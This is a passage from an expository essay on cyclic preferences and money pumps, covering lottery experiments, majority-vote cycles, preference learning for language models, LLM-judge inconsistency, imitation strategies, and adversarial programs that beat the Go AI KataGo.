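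Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a low rate of cycles doesn't prove that people have stable, transitive preferences. An agent that compares single results has no stable preferences, yet with three options it chooses without a cycle at least 19 times in 27. A seller could still take its money using only two portfolios, by repeatedly offering to exchange A for B and B for A, each time for a fee. Because the agent's judgement varies, it would sometimes accept both exchanges, and it would lose money without ever holding a cycle of preferences at one time.

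### What people choose when the money is real

Earlier experiments on regret often left it unclear whether people had cyclic preferences. Many took the results in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) as evidence that people did. Butler and Pogrebna say later work pointed to other explanations, including random error and the effect of listing one prize as two separate outcomes. They therefore showed three prizes for every lottery, even if all three were the same.

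They recruited 100 students at the University of Warwick and designed 11 sets of three lotteries. The prizes in each lottery were equally likely, and the lotteries were independent of one another. One set was this:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10, £10 or £10.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

The chances of winning are the same as for the portfolios. X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. But the average payments differ, at £11 for X, £10 for Y and £12.33 for Z.

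The students chose between the lotteries in all 33 pairs and ranked the three lotteries in each set. After an unrelated task, they did both again. At the end, each student drew one question at random and received the payout from the lottery chosen in that question. One set was a control in which the researchers expected few cycles.

Cycles made up 6% of the choice patterns in the control set and 26.5% in the other ten. The set above produced the most, with 59 of the 100 students choosing in a cycle in the first round and 34 in both rounds. That is too many cycles for students who compared single results or picked transitive rankings at random. The rates for the other nine sets, averaged over both rounds, were all below 8/27, so the limits alone don't rule out chance there.

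When students ranked all three lotteries in the set above, they put Y first 48.5% of the time, but in pairs they chose Y over Z only 35.5% of the time. Anyone who ranks Y first also prefers Y to Z, so no mixture of fixed rankings could produce both figures. The students could have cyclic preferences in pairs, or they could evaluate a lottery differently when a third is available. Butler and Pogrebna think both happen.

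Few of the cycles fit the probable-winner rule. In the first round, all 59 students whose preferences cycled in the set above preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the reverse of what the rule recommends. Across the ten sets, cycles in the reverse direction outnumbered the others by 19 to 7.

Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a model that separates people's real preferences from their errors. It assumes that someone who answers the same question twice has the same preference both times, so any change must be an error. If the error rate for a question were 10%, people would repeat their answer 82% of the time. The model uses the changed answers to estimate the error rates, and then how many people really had each pattern of preferences.

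Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of the students had them, all in the reverse direction. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%. In eight of the sets, the probable-winner rule allows only one pattern of choices, a cycle, but in three of those eight no student repeated that cycle. He concludes that at most a tiny fraction of the students could have followed the rule.

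His model is a poor fit for the set with the most cycles. After seeing all three lotteries together and ranking them, 33 of the 59 students who had chosen in the reverse cycle switched to another pattern, and only 13 others switched to the reverse cycle. The ranking task may have changed their preferences. If so, someone selling swaps to these students might lose many customers by showing them all three lotteries at once.

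Regret theory predicts the reverse cycle, but the experiment was a poor setting for regret because the students saw only what their chosen lottery paid and so couldn't learn what they had missed. For the set above, Birnbaum's formula produces the reverse cycle only if people line up the prizes, comparing £15 with £27 and £3 with £5, as though one draw decided both lotteries. The students may have done this because the screen encouraged it. If so, the defence of regret as a feeling would not apply to them.

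Butler's reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020), accepts that the evidence for cycles in the regret direction is more convincing. He says that no direction was predicted because the experiment's lotteries combined two features that push in opposite directions. They had the winning chances of intransitive dice, but average payments in an order that usually goes with regret cycles. He thinks the results cast doubt on every theory that applies one kind of preference, transitive or intransitive, to all lotteries. His argument that obeying transitivity can lead to a worse choice assumes that the person wants the best chance of the higher return, but few of the students chose as if they did.

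Later tests found fewer cycles. In the 2021 manuscript, Birnbaum gave 22 people each choice 60 times and found significant evidence that seven of them had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, tested the four most productive sets on 220 students, after setting aside 40 whose answers were too inconsistent. This version offered better conditions for regret than the original experiment, because one coloured marble decided the payment from both gambles and people could have known exactly what the other gamble would have paid. Even so, only about 3% of the preference patterns were cyclic after correction for error.

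### Writing preferences as a zero-sum game

Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist, developed a model that allows cyclic preferences and still gives the agent something sensible to choose. It replaces a separate utility for each option with a number for each pair, φ(X, Y), which is positive if the agent prefers X to Y. The model makes two assumptions:

- Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(X, Y) = −φ(Y, X). This property is called skew-symmetry.
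- The number for two lotteries over the options is the average of the numbers for all pairs of options they might produce, weighted by probability.

Expected-utility theory is the special case in which φ(X, Y) is the utility of X minus the utility of Y, and this case excludes cycles. The probable-winner rule for independent options is another special case, in which φ(X, Y) is the chance that X wins minus the chance that Y wins. For the three portfolios, it gives these values:

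| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1/3 | −1/9 |
| **B** | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| **C** | +1/9 | −1/3 | 0 |

The same table, read as payoffs, describes a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. It is a symmetric zero-sum game, and John von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many moves has a mixed strategy that no other strategy beats on average. Here that strategy plays A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7. Against A, it loses 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21 through B and gains 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/21 through C, so it breaks even, as it also does against B and C.

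For an agent with these preferences, the same probabilities describe a lottery over the portfolios. The agent does not prefer any portfolio, or any other lottery over them, to this one. Such a lottery is called a maximal lottery. Rubinstein and Segal describe the objection that cyclic preferences would leave an agent unable to choose, because for every option there is another it prefers. The agent can answer this objection by choosing the maximal lottery.

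In the game, the matrix entry for A against C is what the player who chooses A receives when the other chooses C. In Fishburn's model, the entry describes how one agent, who will receive only one of the two, compares A with C. Swapping A and C reverses the sign in the game because one player's gain is the other's loss, and in the model because preferring A to C rules out preferring C to A.

A player and an agent also use the table differently. A player with a belief about the opponent ranks the rows by average payoff, which rules out a cycle. Fishburn's agent has no opponent. It compares A with B by looking in column B, and A with C by looking in column C. Because the column depends on the alternative, the same table that gives a player transitive preferences can give the agent cyclic ones.

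The difference matters after the random draw. A player whose mixed strategy selects A, and who expects the opponent to use the same mixture, has no reason to change moves, because A, B and C all have an average payoff of 0 against it. But if the maximal lottery gives Fishburn's agent portfolio A, the agent prefers C. A seller who could not sell the agent anything before the draw can now charge it to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A.

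## Cycles in majority votes, populations and pooled ratings of language models

Fishburn's agent has cyclic preferences of its own, but a group can produce a table just like that agent's even if every member ranks the options without a cycle. Each entry in the group's table shows how large a majority favours one option over another, and the cycle arises only from combining the members' votes.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern distinguish preference from domination. They make transitivity an axiom for an individual's preferences and call it "a plausible and generally accepted property". Later in the same chapter, they introduce domination as a relation between imputations, which are ways of dividing the winnings among the players. One imputation dominates another if some group of players would each get more from it and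 can together enforce it. They write that domination is not transitive. Poddiakov's version of the transitivity axiom comes from this later passage, where they temporarily assume that domination is transitive to show how easily one could then find the best division by repeated improvement.

### Dividing a prize by majority vote

Suppose three players have to divide a prize of 1, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Here are three of the possible divisions:

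| Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Y** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Z** | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Players 2 and 3 both get more from Y than from X, so Y dominates X. Players 1 and 3 both get more from Z than from Y, so Z dominates Y. But players 1 and 2 both get more from X than from Z, so X dominates Z.

Each player cares only about his or her own share and ranks the divisions accordingly:

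- Player 1: X, then Z, then Y
- Player 2: Y, then X, then Z
- Player 3: Z, then Y, then X

None of these rankings contains a cycle, and "both get more" is transitive for any fixed pair of players. Majority preference is cyclic because a different pair makes each change. Player 3 supports the moves from X to Y and from Y to Z and therefore prefers Z to X, but the other two players prefer X to Z and outvote player 3.

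Every division loses to some other, so von Neumann and Morgenstern look for a set of divisions rather than a single best one. No member of the set dominates another, and every division outside it is dominated by at least one member. In this game, the three even splits between two players form such a set. Y, which is outside the set, dominates X, which is inside, but Y loses to another member, the split that gives players 1 and 3 half each. The book compares these sets to a society's accepted standards of behaviour, which people can upset only with proposals that the same standards would discredit.

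Some games have no stable set. *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021) explains a ten-player example that William Lucas published in 1967. Three of the players pass a loss around. Whoever has it can pass it on with the help of some of the others, and two of these helpers get a little more each time. These two profit from the cycle much as the dean profited from the professor, although every player prefers a larger payoff.

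An outsider could charge fees in the three-player game too. Suppose the players start with X, treat every vote as the last, and each pay one cent for any change they support. After moving to Y, to Z and back to X, each player has paid two cents and has the same share as at the start. Player 1 paid for two increases, from 0 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to 1/2, after the other two took away player 1's half without compensation in the first vote. Ann was in the same position, because her rival kept replacing his die with a better one before she paid to swap.

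The three rankings are an example of a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, two thirds prefer Y to X, two thirds prefer Z to Y and two thirds prefer X to Z. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation back to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. As with the runners, whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the winner.

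### Populations that go round in cycles

A majority cycle exists at a single moment, but a dominance cycle in a population can also unfold over time, as one strategy after another becomes common. Male side-blotched lizards, which Szolnoki and colleagues list as an example, have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow ones away, and yellow males, which look like females, sneak into the large territories of orange ones. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the most common colour in a Californian population had changed over several years, with each colour giving way to the one that beats it. A male largely inherits his colour, so the cycle doesn't require any lizard to prefer one colour to another.

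Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins looked for similar cycles among people in a laboratory experiment published in 2014. Groups of eight played games like rock-paper-scissors in which each person's earnings depended on the current moves of the whole group. The group's mix of moves showed distinct cycles when players could adjust their moves continuously but only slowly, and weak or no cycles when they all chose at the same time in separate rounds.

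Someone who only wants to earn more will cycle through the moves along with the group, because the best move changes as the others change theirs. So, as with fictitious play, the cycle in the group's moves is not evidence that any of the eight people had cyclic preferences.

### "Preference" as a share of raters or prompts

Researchers who train and test large language models (LLMs) often call a response or a model "preferred" if it wins more than half of a set of comparisons, which can come from many raters, many prompts or both. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) write that one policy, meaning a model's complete way of answering prompts, "is preferred over (or simply wins against)" another if it wins at least half the time. A policy in this sense is a strategy, so "preferred" here means "beats".

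They give an example in which three raters score three responses. The same numbers can describe one judge who scores the answers of three models to three prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| **B** | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| **C** | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The judge is consistent on each prompt, ranking the models C > A > B on the first, B > C > A on the second and A > B > C on the third. But A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 2 and 3, and C beats A on prompts 1 and 2. The win rates therefore form a cycle, in which each model beats the next on two thirds of the prompts.

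A user who will ask the three prompts equally often and cares about the average score is indifferent among the models, while a user who knows which prompt is coming will pick the model that answers it best. Neither has cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues also use these nine numbers to make intransitive dice, with each model's scores as the faces of a three-sided die. When the dice are rolled independently, each beats the next with probability 5/9. Comparing the models on the same prompt raises this to 6/9.

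Different measures of quality can produce a cycle, just as different prompts can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as votes on which of two language models is better, and finds a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. But it counts a subject if any three measures produce a cycle among any three models, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find by searching, not how often one would affect somebody who had already chosen a few measures and models.

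### Training on pooled preferences

The standard way to train language models on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a single score, r. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for connecting scores with comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

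share of raters who prefer y to z = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

More than half the raters are then supposed to prefer whichever response has the higher score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can match all the majorities if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. This holds for any way of assigning scores, not only Bradley-Terry. They assume that each rater has a strict ranking, so any cycle comes entirely from combining the raters' preferences.

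*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on a cycle still produces scores, but they depend on which pairs the raters happened to compare. Suppose A, B and C are now responses to one prompt, and the three columns of the table are three equal groups of raters. If the raters compare only A with B and B with C, two thirds choose A over B and two thirds choose B over C. The formula treats each result as odds of 2 to 1 and multiplies them to get odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. It therefore predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, but only a third do. If a different pair were missing, a different response would get the highest score.

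In 2023, Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed to do without the single score. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, has two parts. A preference model first learns to take a prompt and two responses and estimate the share of people who prefer the first response. Two language models then play a game in which each one's payoff is the share of people who would prefer its response. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

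choose π to maximise the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the average share of people who prefer a response from π to one from π′. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In training, the current model generates one response and a blend of the current and original models generates the other. The reward is the preference model's estimate. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of game to train diffusion models, which are common in image generation.

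For the three responses above, the Nash learning solution gives each one a third of the time, which wins half the comparisons against any rival. (This is also a maximal lottery.) Small changes in the mix of raters barely alter this solution, but they can completely change the answers of a model trained only to maximise reward. Suppose the group that ranks A first grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each. If raters compare every pair equally often, A gets the highest reward, and the model trained only on reward will always answer A. If the group that ranks B first is the larger one instead, that model will always answer B. In the first case, Nash learning gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

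Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the mixture suits a diverse population better. Their argument concerns how to treat raters who disagree, and it doesn't depend on whether cyclic preferences are irrational.

Liu and colleagues show that Nash learning mixes its answers exactly when no response wins a majority against every other, so a cycle alone is not enough. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%, so the trained model always gives the fourth.

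### How common majority cycles are

With only three responses, cycles are fairly rare. Raters can rank three responses in six ways, and when Liu and colleagues drew the shares of these six rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. With more responses, cycles become almost inevitable. If at least three raters each pick a ranking at random, the chance of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

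1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. The same form of bound holds if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. In that version, each rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its popularity.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Their theorem supports this when the panel of raters is fixed and the list of responses grows. But if the list is fixed and the responses differ in popularity, a large enough panel will almost certainly produce no cycle, because more than half of all possible raters prefer the more popular response in every pair. Many of the cycles in the theorem therefore come from having few raters rather than from lasting disagreement in the population. A single cycle among poor responses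 also counts, even if everyone agrees on which response is best.

Researchers can also build cycles into the data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) starts from responses rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. It picks three responses so that A is better than B on one quality, B is better than C on another and C is better than A on a third, then labels the preferred response in each pair by that quality alone. Some preference models can learn these labels. If a fourth response is better than the other three on every quality, the models learn that it is best before they learn the cycle. These results show what such models can represent, but they don't show that any rater held all three preferences at once.

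### One judge and one prompt

To test whether a judge has cyclic preferences, researchers must ask the same judge about every pair of responses, keeping the prompt, the responses and the standard of judgement fixed. Language models now do much of this judging, so there is plenty of data.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. For each instruction, the judges compared three models' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23%.

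Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. This is the reverse of the example with three prompts, where the judge was consistent on each prompt and the cycle appeared only in the win rates. Cycles in a judge's verdicts on individual prompts are therefore not good evidence of cycles in the win rates, or vice versa.

The averages still didn't fit a single score for each model perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, broke even with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If each model had a single score, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Such discrepancies are not cycles, but they matter for benchmarks, because only a fifth of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the baseline.

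Part of the inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, changing the order reversed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was less biased, but some of its verdicts were non-transitive even on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality. This would resemble the example of the woman with the Christmas ornaments, who compares two boxes by their red balls and another two by their green ones.

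*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and reports fewer cycles in the choices of the more capable ones, which is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo's lower rate.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but a third to two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Even a low rate can affect many documents because eight summaries make 56 sets of three. A rate of 0.8% therefore means almost one cycle for every two documents.

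On the worst document, Mistral-Small's verdicts formed cycles in 17 of the 56 sets (30.4%), while flipping a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% on average. Gupta and Kumar describe the violations as "sparse noise" in one place and as "not random noise" in another. Their data are consistent with a mix of the two, in which most cycles come from occasional errors in comparing similar summaries and a few documents make a judge's verdicts highly inconsistent.

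Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from the 1940s [sic] to count such cycles.

 If a judge has compared every pair of n items and T of the sets of three form cycles, the measure is

ζ = 1 − T / (the largest number of cycles possible with n items)

The coefficient ζ is 1 for a judge with no cycles and 0 for a judge with as many cycles as possible. Eight items allow at most 20 cycles, so Mistral-Small's 17 would give a ζ of 0.15.

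Pokharel and colleagues distinguish consistency within a run, meaning the absence of cycles, from agreement between repeated runs. A judge that picked a new ranking at random for every run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would keep changing, whereas one that always gave the same cyclic verdicts would agree between runs but be inconsistent within each. When they had three language models prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

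Repeated runs can also form a pool. A judge that follows one of Condorcet's three rankings in each run, chosen at random, never produces a cycle within a run, but over many runs it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues propose that something like this happens inside language models, which learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life.

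They first tested whether a single ranking plus random error could explain the answers. If so, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. A model can break the rule without forming a cycle, for example by choosing A over B and B over C 80% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time. But some of the answers did form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

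A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' answers better than one ranking did. This supports the proposal, but conflicting values can't be the whole explanation. For OLMo 3 7B, the best fit on city populations used almost five rankings, though which city is larger doesn't depend on people's values. Several sets of mistaken guesses seem a more likely explanation there. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

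### When one system acts on the pooled relation

A group's cycle becomes a single agent's cycle when the agent makes its own choices by the pooled relation. Suppose a company uses model A from the table of three prompts. It switches whenever another model beats its current one on most of its test prompts, and each switch costs $1,000. C beats A on two of the three prompts, so the company switches to C. It then switches to B, which beats C, and back to A, which beats B, having spent $3,000 to end up with the model it started with. The judge was consistent on every prompt, but the company strictly prefers C to A, B to C and A to B at the same time, and will pay $1,000 to act on each preference. A company that switched only for a higher average score would have stayed with A.

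In Nash learning, the preference model that guides training may contain a cycle, but the trained model only gives each response with a certain probability, like a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors. Those probabilities don't show whether the trained model would pay to exchange one response for another.

Other systems do use pairwise verdicts when they choose. One might keep a single response and replace it whenever a new one beats it. With three responses in a cycle, the one that enters last always wins. A system that ranks people for housing has to break cycles somehow, and Pokharel and colleagues object that a person's place in the queue may then depend on arbitrary details of the method. This is unfair to the person, but a system that sticks to one ranking can't be made to switch from one option to the next around the cycle.

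An AI agent that traded on behalf of Condorcet's three groups could lose money through a cycle of trades. Suppose it holds A and will pay a small fee for any exchange that most of the people it represents prefer. It will swap A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up with A again after paying three fees. Everyone it represents has a transitive ranking, and all of them would prefer that it had made no trades.

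## Losing through predictable play and losing through cyclic preferences

The AI agent that traded for Condorcet's three groups lost money because it preferred each new option to the one it held. A game player without such preferences can lose just as steadily if her opponent can predict each move and beat it. Economists sometimes call this a money pump too, although the trader and the player have different weaknesses and need different remedies.

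### A player who copies the winner

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, study a rule they call "imitate-the-best". The imitator copies her opponent's last move if the opponent earned more than she did in that round, and otherwise repeats her own. The idea came from one of their experiments, in which people played a market game against computer programs that followed various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the imitator.

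Imitation does much worse in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the imitator starts with rock and the opponent knows her rule. As before, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

| Round | Imitator | Opponent | Imitator's payoff | Opponent's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 8 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 10 |
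| 6 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 12 |

The opponent's lead grows by 2 in every round, and nothing in the imitator's rule will stop it. Yet in all six rounds she prefers winning to tying and tying to losing. Her moves cycle because she copies whatever has just beaten her. If she learned before round 2 that the opponent was about to play scissors, she would want to play rock, and she would win.

### Which games allow unlimited losses

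To find out which games have this effect, Duersch and colleagues measure how far one player finishes ahead of the other in a round. With π(x, y) for the payoff to move x against move y, the lead is

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x).

They define imitation as subject to a money pump if, for at least one first move by the imitator, an opponent can make the sum of these leads grow without limit. They consider the toughest possible opponent, who knows the imitator's rule and first move, never makes a mistake and cares only about the total lead. If this opponent cannot make the total lead grow without limit, no other opponent can.

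They prove that in a symmetric game with finitely many moves, an opponent can pump an imitator if and only if the game contains a "generalized rock-paper-scissors" game, which is a set of moves in which every move loses to another move in the set. Losing means earning less than the opponent in that round. Such a set always contains a dominance cycle, because if one keeps going from a move to another in the set that beats it, some move must eventually repeat. The moves in a dominance cycle also form such a set, so the condition is equivalent to the game having a dominance cycle.

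A cycle makes a pump possible. Suppose the imitator starts with a move from the set. The opponent wins with another move from the set, and the imitator copies it. Some third move in the set beats that one, so the opponent can win again, and so on forever. If d is the smallest winning margin in the set, the opponent's lead after T rounds is at least d × T.

For the converse, suppose the opponent can push the lead past any limit. Each round can add only a limited amount, so he must be able to win as many rounds as he likes. We can leave out the rounds he doesn't win, because the imitator keeps her move after them. In the rounds that remain, she always plays the move that last beat her. Since there are finitely many moves, she must eventually repeat one. The moves she played from its first appearance to its second form a dominance cycle, because each lost to the next.

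By the same reasoning, in a game with n moves and no cycle, the opponent can win at most n − 1 rounds, because one more win would make the imitator return to an earlier move. With two moves, the opponent can win at most once.

Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. One condition that guarantees this is that each move has a score, f, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. Suppose the imitator starts with y and the opponent wins with x₁, then x₂, then x₃. His total lead is

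[f(x₁) − f(y)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₃) − f(x₂)] = f(x₃) − f(y).

The middle terms cancel, so he gains no more from three wins than he could have by playing x₃ from the start. The bettor's payments for changing runner and opponent cancelled in the same way.

A market with two firms can meet this condition. Suppose each firm decides how many units to make, production costs nothing, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units. A firm that makes x units then has the score x(12 − x). If both make 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If the opponent raises its output to 6, the price falls to $2, and the opponent earns $12 while the imitator earns $8. In the next round the imitator also makes 6, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. The opponent is $4 ahead and can never extend its lead, because 6 units has the highest possible score.

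In *Once Beaten, Never Again*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) prove the same one-round limit for exact potential games. In these games, when either player alone changes her move, her payoff changes by the same amount as a single function of both players' moves.

The result depends on whom the imitator copies. In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025), a player copies a friend who has the same role in a separate game. Imitation is then unbeatable only if the moves have a fixed order of strength and the payoff from each doesn't depend on what the other players do. Otherwise, a move that worked for the friend can be the wrong one to copy, because the friend may face different opponents.

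### Falling behind and losing money

A player can fall further behind an opponent while still making money. Suppose someone pays both rock-paper-scissors players $5 for each round, and the loser pays the winner $1. After losing six rounds, the imitator has earned $24 and the opponent $36. The opponent's lead of $12 will keep growing, so this is a money pump by the definition of Duersch and colleagues. But the imitator gets $4 richer every round and would rather play than not. In the market with two firms, there is no pump by their definition, although the imitator's profit falls from $16 a round to nothing. The definition suits their question of whether a simple rule can survive in competition with cleverer ones, but it doesn't identify agents who lose by their own standards, as the professor did when she paid $3 to get her own contract back.

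Duersch and colleagues describe money pumps, even small ones, as "a feature of irrationality that a rational opponent would take advantage of". It is reasonable to criticise the imitator for ignoring an obvious pattern in her opponent's play when she wants to win. But the criticism applies to how she chooses her moves. Her ranking of the results is sound, and a better rule for choosing moves would let her satisfy it.

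### Measuring exploitability

Game theorists measure how much a predictable player can lose by the exploitability of her strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as the amount by which a best response does better than the value of the game. The value, v, is the average payoff that a player can guarantee herself by playing as well as possible. If u(τ, σ) is the average payoff to strategy τ against strategy σ, then

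exploitability of σ = (the largest u(τ, σ) over all strategies τ) − v.

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss. A mixture of moves never earns more than the best move in it, so a strategy's exploitability is the most that any single move earns against it.

| Strategy | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
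| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock 1/6, paper 1/3, scissors 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always rock" can lose 1 per round, the most any strategy can lose. The imitator keeps changing her move, but she can lose just as much to an opponent who knows her rule. Choosing only her first move at random would hardly help. She would break even on average in the first round, but the opponent could then work out all her later moves from the first. To protect herself, she has to give up imitation and draw a new move at random every round. With the even mixture, she breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows her strategy.

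A player can be exploitable in a game without a dominance cycle. If both players can choose only rock or paper, "always rock" still has an exploitability of 1. An imitator who started with rock would lose one round and play paper from then on.

A player with coherent preferences can still lose every round by being predictable. If she uses fictitious play, responding to the opponent's past moves, and settles ties in a fixed way, an opponent who repeats her calculation knows what she will play and can beat it every time. She loses because her beliefs about the opponent are wrong in every round, not because of her preferences.

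### Why randomizing doesn't help the trader

The even mixture protects a player because her opponent has to choose without knowing which move she has drawn. An opponent who could see her move before choosing would win every round. A seller of swaps has that advantage because he can see what the trader holds before making an offer.

Suppose the professor tosses a coin each time the dean offers her a contract, accepting on heads and refusing on tails. The dean repeats any offer she refuses. Each swap now takes two offers on average, so a full circuit takes about six offers instead of three, but it still costs her $3. Whenever the coin shows tails, she keeps a contract she likes less than the one on offer, even allowing for the price of switching. The coin slows her losses, but her preferences still form a cycle. Fishburn's agent had the same problem after its lottery.

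The professor could also play rock-paper-scissors against the dean. If she chose each move at random with equal probability, he could not expect to profit from the game, but he could keep selling her contracts between rounds.

| | Predictable player | Trader with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **What the adversary must know** | How the player will choose her next move | Which swaps the trader wants and what she will pay for them |
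| **What the adversary exploits** | A move to which there is a winning reply | A strict preference for the next option at every point in the loop |
| **What the victim gets at each step** | A result she wanted to avoid | An option she prefers to the one she gave up, even at the price |
| **What repairs it** | A strategy that holds up even against an opponent who knows it | Preferences without a cycle (self-control can save her money while the cycle remains) |

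One way to distinguish the two kinds of loss is to reveal the adversary's plan to the victim. A player who learns the opponent's next move can choose a better reply without changing her preferences. Knowing the plan may protect a trader with cyclic preferences from the simplest money pumps, but the Upfront Money Pump is designed to work on an agent who knows every offer in advance.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

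The Go program KataGo is an example of an exploitable AI. It is open source, learned mainly by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat it. The best of these won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was searching deeply enough that the researchers estimated it was much stronger than the best human players.

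The specialised program that beat KataGo was bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers also let the public play against it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The three kinds of player therefore form a dominance cycle, in which the specialised program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the specialised program.

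The games against humans were an imperfect test, because the program chose its moves as if its opponents would respond like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped it much. The program had trouble even with some other versions of KataGo, so its skill seemed to be in exploiting particular weaknesses.

Its results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, since a better adversary might have won more often. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players draw lots for who moves first, the value of the game is 0. A program that wins 97.3% of its games and loses the rest averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. Against an opponent trained to beat it, this version of KataGo was thus almost as exploitable as a player who always chooses rock.

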